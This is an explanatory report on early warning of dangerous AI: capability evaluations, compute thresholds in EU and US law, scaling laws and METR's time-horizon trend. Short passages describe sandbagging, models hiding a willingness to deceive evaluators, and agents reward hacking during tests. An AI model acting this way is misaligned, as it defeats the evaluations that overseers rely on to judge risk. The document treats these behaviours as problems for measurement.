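# Early Warning of Dangerous AI: Measuring Current Systems and Extrapolating from the Past

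## Two sources of warning: present measurement and past record

Early warning of dangerous AI means finding out that an AI system can cause serious harm, or help a person cause it, before that harm occurs. The main concerns are help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale hacking, and systems that operate outside anyone's control. Warning matters because AI systems change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose useless or even harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

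Warning of dangerous AI can come from measuring present systems or from extrapolating from the past. Present measurement covers systems that exist now or are in training. It includes dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do (or help a person do) something that could cause severe harm. It also includes measuring training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Extrapolation either extends a trend in capability or draws on a record of earlier incidents. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators can interact with a model that exists but can only infer the abilities of one that does not.

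### Where the sources overlap

The division is useful but not clean. Every point on a capability trend began as a measurement of a model that was new at the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, shows how analysts turn those measurements into a line. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) reach saturation within months or a few years: models score so high that the test no longer registers improvement. No single benchmark therefore covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched many of them together with one equation:

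$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that should score 73%, and a model three units above should score 95%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Models that have taken several of the same tests link those tests, and the fit finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI has since moved to 41 benchmarks. It rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the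 developer Anthropic, is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, is at 150. It also refits everything as new scores arrive, so old values can shift slightly. The index reduces ability to one number, so a highly specialised model can get a low score while being very capable in its own field. This is a weakness for warnings about hacking or biology, because the danger may come from ability in a single field.

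A forecaster who extends the line must also choose which curve to fit. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without that technique. At the slower pace, the best score would have risen from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 to about 142 two years later. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the four, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Several accelerating curves did about as well, so the same data support quite different forecasts. Those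 three measures also draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in fields where it can't.

Training compute has the opposite problem. It looks like a pure present measurement, but a FLOP count means nothing for danger without a past link between compute and ability. Ho and colleagues model that link as

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

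where $F_m$ is the training compute in FLOP, $k$ is the gain in ability from more compute, and $b$ stands for the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Meta's Llama models they estimate $k$ at about 0.168, and they find $b$ rising by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given ability then falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or roughly 6, every year. Suppose a regulator sets a compute threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP because models of that size show some worrying ability. A year later, at that rate, a developer could reach the same ability with about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and stay well below the line. The estimate is also very rough (the three families give anything from no reduction to a factor of 50), which leaves the regulator with little idea how often to revise the number.

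Incident records also provide both kinds of warning. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor record things that have gone wrong with AI systems. They are useful as warnings because of what they imply about future incidents, but an incident involving a model still in use is also evidence about a current system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows from disease surveillance and treats incident counts as a noisy signal rather than a direct measure of harm, because the collections give an incomplete view of the underlying risk.

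Timing gives another way to sort all of these. A leading indicator moves before the change of interest, and a lagging indicator moves after it. The same indicator can be both, depending on the change. A capability evaluation is a leading indicator of harm but a lagging indicator of ability, since a model can pass only once it has the skill. An incident is a lagging indicator of the harm it records, but a precursor incident, a smaller event of the same kind, can come before a serious one. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers who run low-resource tests throughout training and look for departures from the pattern of earlier models. One such test is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text and can give a reading before ordinary benchmarks are useful. This practice combines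 both sources of warning by comparing a present measurement with a baseline from past models.

Good leading indicators remain scarce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists real-time indicators of rapid capability gains as a gap in the field, and proposes that developers report measures such as the share of code that AI writes and the number and length of experiments that AI agents run. Ho and colleagues tried to detect accelerations early from benchmark scores alone. In simulated data, their method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, provided that all models sped up and the noise was moderate. It also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none, and they recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation.

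### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who might do what harm, and by what steps. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, describes the steps as a ladder. A state laboratory starts with most of the rungs in place (money, staff, materials) and a novice with few, so the same model can create very different levels of risk depending on who uses it. On this account, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. An evaluation should therefore estimate how much the model adds to what the actor can already do with existing tools.

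Experts then look for the bottleneck, the step that currently stops the actor. For a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, it might be practical laboratory skill. Evaluators usually can't test the harmful act itself, for legal and safety reasons, so they build proxy tasks. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common designs, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble the threat:

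- A relative capability assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe. It takes days, and if the new model scores consistently lower, testing can usually stop there.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for the missing skill, for instance with troubleshooting questions in virology, and uses human experts' scores as the yardstick. It takes anywhere from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings are worrying.
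- A threat simulation assessment runs a long stretch of the scenario with safe substitutes. Some novices work with the model and others with only ordinary resources, and the difference in their success is the uplift.

The ability a model shows in testing depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into bringing out its best performance. They vary the prompts, give the model tools, and let it use more computation on each answer. They often also test a version that rarely refuses requests, because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user would access anyway.

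Finally, evaluators compare the result with a threshold. This step depends most on judgement, because someone has to decide what score on a proxy task means that the bottleneck is gone. A common rule is that the bottleneck remains as long as a novice using the model performs well below expert level, which assumes that sub-expert ability is not dangerous. Threat simulations need fewer assumptions about bottlenecks, but they can overstate the danger, because a study that supplies a laboratory, the materials and a clear goal removes obstacles that a real attacker would face.

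### What a failed test proves

Barnett and Thiergart's main argument is that tests can put a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one, because a model that fails a task may still be able to do it. In their best example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning software that provides tools and a working procedure, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim describes only a testing configuration unless it explains how the capability was elicited.

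The same problem affects forecasts from tests. Developers test at intervals and count on a milder precursor ability appearing early enough for them to add protection before the dangerous one arrives. Barnett and Thiergart see little support for this assumption. The gap between the two abilities may be shorter than the interval between tests, or one improvement may produce both at once.

Developers largely accept that tests can underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The counterargument is that strong elicitation and a safety margin can bring the bound close enough to the truth to act on. To assess misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could, and they have access that attackers lack,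 such as versions without safety training and the ability to train the model further on the dangerous task. They can then leave room for techniques that outsiders will invent after release, or give the result an expiry date. Barnett and Thiergart grant that this could work in principle, though they think current evaluations fall well short of it. Evaluators also lose their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it).

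The reply is fairly convincing for amateurs but much less so for states. It also leaves open how wide the margin should be. The obvious guide is how far better prompts and tools raised the scores of earlier models, an approach the Frontier Model Forum suggests for models that improve only a little on their predecessors. So even a careful measurement of a current model includes an extrapolation from the past. No margin is fully satisfactory, since one wide enough to cover a jump from 5% to 71% would count almost any model as dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released new models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

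### Capability and propensity

A safety margin for better tools, however large, does not account for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. Whether a model would do this depends on its propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities (what it can do). Dangerous propensities and dangerous capabilities can occur separately. An obedient model may help a malicious user, and a disobedient one may lack the skill to do much damage.

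Measuring a propensity takes different mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the observation that more capability consistently helps on a task, while a propensity can be too weak or too strong. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a model does best with the middle option, and either too much caution or too much appetite for risk will lead it astray. They therefore write the probability of success as a product of two S-curves:

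$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper edges of the ideal band, $a$ sets how sharp the edges are, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. If $b_u$ goes to infinity, the second curve drops out and leaves the ordinary capability curve, which has the same shape as the one the ECI is based on.

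Romero-Alvarado and colleagues raised and lowered each propensity in six families of language models. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-back tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted better than either alone. The four traits they measured were mild, though: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds further traits, but a willingness to deceive evaluators is harder to measure, because a model that has it may hide it. Evaluators can set traps in which a model seems able to misbehave unseen. Barnett and Thiergart note that such traps can catch bad behaviour but never show that a model is safe. Incident records matter more for propensity than for capability, since they show what models did outside staged tests.

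### Responsible scaling policies

A warning is of little use unless someone has agreed to act on it. A responsible scaling policy is a developer's published set of rules that ties safeguards to what its models can do. METR, a nonprofit evaluator then called ARC Evals, described the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The developer states which capabilities its current protections can handle, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up. According to METR, a good policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability named in advance. It also specifies the protections required, the tests that should catch early signs of reaching a threshold, the response if a model passes one before protections are ready (including a pause), and how outsiders can check compliance. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025.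 Most were called frontier safety frameworks, while Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR warned at the outset that the scheme depends on tests that reliably catch early signs without constant false alarms, and that nobody could be sure of building them.

### Scoring the warnings

METR's worry applies just as much to trends and incident records. Seven cases between 2023 and December 2026 allow a comparison, and each calls for the same four entries: what the measurement showed, what the past record implied, what then happened, and the lead time, which is the interval between a warning and the event it warned of. Measurement and record each receive one of four outcomes, and they can differ on the same event:

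- hit: the source gave a warning and the event followed;
- miss: the event came without a warning from that source;
- false alarm: the source gave a warning and the event did not follow;
- correct silence: there was no warning and no event.

Evidence counts as a warning only if someone could have read it at the time, since almost any disaster has precursors in hindsight. A developer may see a test result months before the public does, which gives the developer a longer lead time.

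False alarms are hard to identify. If a developer sees a worrying score, adds safeguards, and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong or the safeguards may have worked. The fairest approach is to judge a warning by its specific claim. If the warning was that a model could help a novice build a weapon, later evidence about the model's abilities can settle whether that was true, even if no attack occurs. Without such evidence, we can't tell whether the warning was a false alarm.

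Correct silence is weak evidence that a source of warning is reliable, because severe events are rare and a source that never gave a warning would be correctly silent nearly every time. Rarity also means that most warnings can be false when a source gives them often. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles in 10 periods out of 100, and the method of Ho and colleagues detects all 10 but also gives a false alarm in 38% of the other 90. It would raise about 44 alarms, of which 10 would be real.

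## Training compute as a threshold

Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will take. Capability tests require a model that is at least partly trained, and incidents occur only once people are using it. This is largely why compute became the first legal trigger for rules on advanced AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, set one of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Above that threshold, the European Commission presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk.

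In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects companies to estimate their total training compute before they start a large run, since they plan such runs and reserve the chips in advance. A company has two weeks to notify the Commission if its estimate is above the threshold. Otherwise, it has to keep counting, because later training adds to the total. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed tying the notice to when a developer commits resources to pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge general dataset.

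### Estimating the compute

For a standard language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text that the model learns from). The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

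Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is nearly four times the EU's line and well under half of the American one. Meta could have done this sum before it switched on a single chip. The run passed $10^{25}$ FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through, and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach $10^{26}$.

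The guidelines also describe a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which peak at 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, this comes to about $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 16%, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Cloud providers know how many chips a customer used and for how long, so they can check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

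Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. If a developer privately generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out compute used for evaluations and failed experiments. They can also leave out the compute that trained a parent model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

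### What scaling laws predicted

A compute threshold makes sense only if compute predicts something relevant to danger. It predicts loss best, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (the logarithm of perplexity). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

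Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of model size and data:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{P^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was, since text is never fully predictable. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives a loss of about 1.99. Its successor Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.94. The two took similar amounts of compute to train ($5.0 \times 10^{23}$ and $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP), but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60%. So even in 2022, a FLOP count left a good deal of a model's ability unexplained without details of how the model was trained.

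OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case of a developer using these laws to make a forecast. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It then tried to predict an ability, measured by the pass rate on a collection of programming problems called HumanEval, using models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The report also describes a reasoning task on which earlier models had got worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

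### Why predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected many more cases in which extrapolation seemed to fail. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted from the smaller models' scores. On simple arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and then improved sharply. If dangerous skills emerge this way, periodic testing may provide no warning, as Barnett and Thiergart feared.

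Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the tests. Suppose that an answer has $k$ tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and that only a perfect answer counts. The score is then roughly

$$\text{score} \approx p^k$$

When all ten tokens of an answer must be right, a model scores 0.1% if its chance of getting each token right is $p = 0.5$, 35% if $p = 0.9$, and 74% if $p = 0.97$. So the score can stay near zero and then rise sharply while the underlying skill improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. Larger test sets also showed that the small models were already doing better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in BIG-bench,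 a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

This explains many of the jumps well, but it is only partly reassuring. An exploit with nine correct steps out of ten usually does nothing, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to measure danger. Tracking partial progress is still useful because it can give warning while the pass rate is near zero. Some of the jumps may also be real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a particular value, even with smoother scoring.

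Later work tried to forecast abilities directly. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute, with an average error of about 6 percentage points for a combined score on a set of hard tasks and about 18 for individual tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compressed the benchmark scores of about 100 public models from different families into a few underlying measures of ability. Within a family, these measures rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families gained much more ability than others from the same compute. Across families, scores on harder tasks followed an S-curve as underlying ability increased. Ruan and colleagues could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models and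 simpler tests.

The method works across families largely because it replaces compute with measured ability, which counts against using compute as the threshold. A company contesting its classification can give the Commission forecast benchmark results, including ones from scaling analyses. The Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. Owen's forecasting errors suggest that benchmark forecasts are decent evidence about general ability but poor evidence about any single dangerous skill.

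### Models above and below the EU's line

By 2025, models below $10^{25}$ FLOP were doing better than some above it. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, shows how large the gap became:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | above | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ | below | 71.5% |
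| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about $5 \times 10^{26}$ | above | 87.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | about $6 \times 10^{24}$ | probably below | 87.6% |

The figure for Grok 4 is Epoch AI's estimate. The figures for the two Chinese models come mainly from the formula. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so $P$ counts only the parameters in use (37 billion for DeepSeek-R1 and 32 billion for Kimi K2.5). Kimi K2.5's figure covers only pre-training, and later training would have had to add about 70% for the model to exceed the threshold. The leading closed models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5, are almost certainly above the threshold, though Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no public compute figure for any of the closed 2026 releases in an audit sample.

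Reasoning training explains much of R1's result. DeepSeek took its own V3 model and trained it to work through problems at length, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. This took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 80%, up from V3's 39%. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) had recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they considered typical of large models. R1 shows that a small amount of extra compute can bring a large gain. Counting that compute, as the Commission does, barely helps, because another 5% leaves the model on the same side of the threshold. The amount of extra compute has also grown. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4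 showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

A model can also perform better without further training if it uses more compute on each answer. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, the model solved 75.7% of a set of visual puzzles. With 172 times as much compute per puzzle, it solved 87.5%. A threshold based on training compute does not account for this difference. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would perform like one trained with $10^{25}$.

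Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, and the resulting model scored 72.6% on AIME. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the same base model, it scored 47%. A distilled model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, but under the Commission's guidelines that compute doesn't count towards the distilled model's total.

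Finally, better algorithms have been weakening the EU's threshold since negotiators settled on it in December 2023, because the same ability takes less and less compute to reach. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the compute required falls sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that required $10^{25}$ FLOP in December 2023 would need only about $5 \times 10^{22}$ three years later, which is below even the $10^{23}$ FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Even if the requirement fell only threefold each year, it would drop to about a twenty-seventh of the threshold over the same period.

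The Act claims that models above the line are the ones that match the most advanced. By that standard, measuring current systems failed with R1, which roughly equalled OpenAI's o1, then among the best public reasoning models, on mathematics. R1's FLOP count gave no warning of this. Kimi K2.5 is a less clear case because the best closed models were still somewhat ahead of it. Extrapolating from the past did better. In May 2024, about eight months before R1's release, Heim and Koessler warned in general terms that improving algorithms would weaken the link between a fixed line and risk. But they expected the change to be gradual, and reasoning training brought much of it within a few months. A fixed line also produces more false alarms as it ages. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the best models when Meta released it, but a new model of the same ability in 2026 would be far behind them and still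 trigger the presumption.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler proposed that regulators use training compute to choose which developers must notify them and test their models. The tests, not compute, would then determine which safeguards are necessary. Compute suits the first step because it is easy to calculate and hard to reduce without making the model less capable, at least with a given training method. It also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold exempts small developers. At 40% utilisation, $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 7 million H100 chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Alternatives such as capability tests are better guides to risk, but they come later and cost more. Developers make a similar trade-off when deciding when to test. The Frontier Model Forum lists planned increases in model size among the factors that affect their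 timing.

The defence works well against the complaint that the line catches harmless models, because a developer above it has to do some extra work and can contest the classification. Misses are a much bigger problem for a filter, because a model below the line might not be tested at all. Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds would soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler thought that this criticism overlooked the limited role they had in mind for thresholds. But R1 and Kimi K2.5 are a problem even for that role, since both fell below the line and would have been sensible models to test.

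*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a better reply. It argues that the developers with the most compute will usually discover a dangerous ability first, because they benefit from better algorithms too, and that smaller developers will reach it later. On this view, tests of the largest models also give warning about small ones. Results on GPQA Diamond fit this pattern. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's score about six months later, with roughly an eightieth of the compute. The true delay may be longer, because a single, nearly saturated test can hide remaining differences. Six months' notice helps if governments use it to prepare for the ability to spread. It does little to make the smaller model safer, especially when its developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5.

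The obvious fix is to add a second filter based on ability. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* applies the method of Ruan and colleagues to the AI Act. It combines scores from several benchmarks into one measure and compares the result with a reference model that the regulator chooses. This would have caught R1. However, the benchmarks include HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, which leading models had nearly saturated by early 2026, so the regulator would have to keep replacing them. The method would also give the regulator less advance notice than a compute threshold, unless it acted on forecast scores.

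### Compute thresholds in law at the end of 2026

The EU's compute threshold is the lowest of the main legal ones. Since August 2025, providers of models above it have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Enforcement began a year later, and the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules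 for high-risk AI systems, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows no such delay for general-purpose models.

The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and has been under pressure to do so. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass $10^{25}$ FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold would remove many false alarms, but it would still miss models like R1.

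Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This may be the most useful part of the scheme, since it lets evidence from tests override the FLOP count. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that the Commission had de-prioritised some of its work for the year, including rules on the criteria for designation.

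In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to notify the government, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the model's weights. It set a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, where a small specialised model might be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule under the order requiring regular reports, but never finished it.

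California then put the $10^{26}$ figure into state law. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law, with the same compute threshold and revenue test. The bill that New York's legislature originally passed had also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

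## The METR time-horizon trend and the forecasts made from it

A model's training compute is a poor guide to what it can do, so many forecasters plot measured ability against release date instead. The best-known plot is from METR, which rates each model by its time horizon, meaning how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR also uses the trend to judge risk. When it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, it checked whether the model fitted the historical trend, then extended the trend and compared the predicted abilities with its threat models.

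### How METR measures a time horizon

METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results. It collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

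An AI agent (a model running in a loop with tools) then makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which the agent games the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length, which we can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $H$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. When $t = H$, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of 5 hours and $\beta$ is 0.7. It should succeed on 33% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of twenty-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about an hour and a quarter, so it would still fail one in five tasks of that length.

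The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original estimates. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so an employee who already knows the codebase might be much quicker.

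### The first trend and the January 2026 revision

METR published its first trend in March 2025, finding that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also considered a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, but rejected it because its early part looks just like an exponential. Small differences in the data would therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, the trend can't be used to predict when growth might stop.

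In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its estimates, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old figures for the earliest models. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

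With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, although the models had not changed. This lowered the early end of the trend line and raised the late end, which made the line steeper. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured both ways and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). By that ratio, a doubling time of 165 days on the old scale becomes about 137 days on the new one, so the new tasks account for most of the apparent speed-up since 2023.

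Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion by letting the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon of about 3.5 minutes is near the start of this flat range, so a trend that includes GPT-4 may overstate later growth.

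However, the flat stretch doesn't account for the recent pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was already past it, with a revised horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which is about 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

### Extrapolating from five hours

If a horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $m$ months it is

$$H = H_0 \times 2^{m/d}$$

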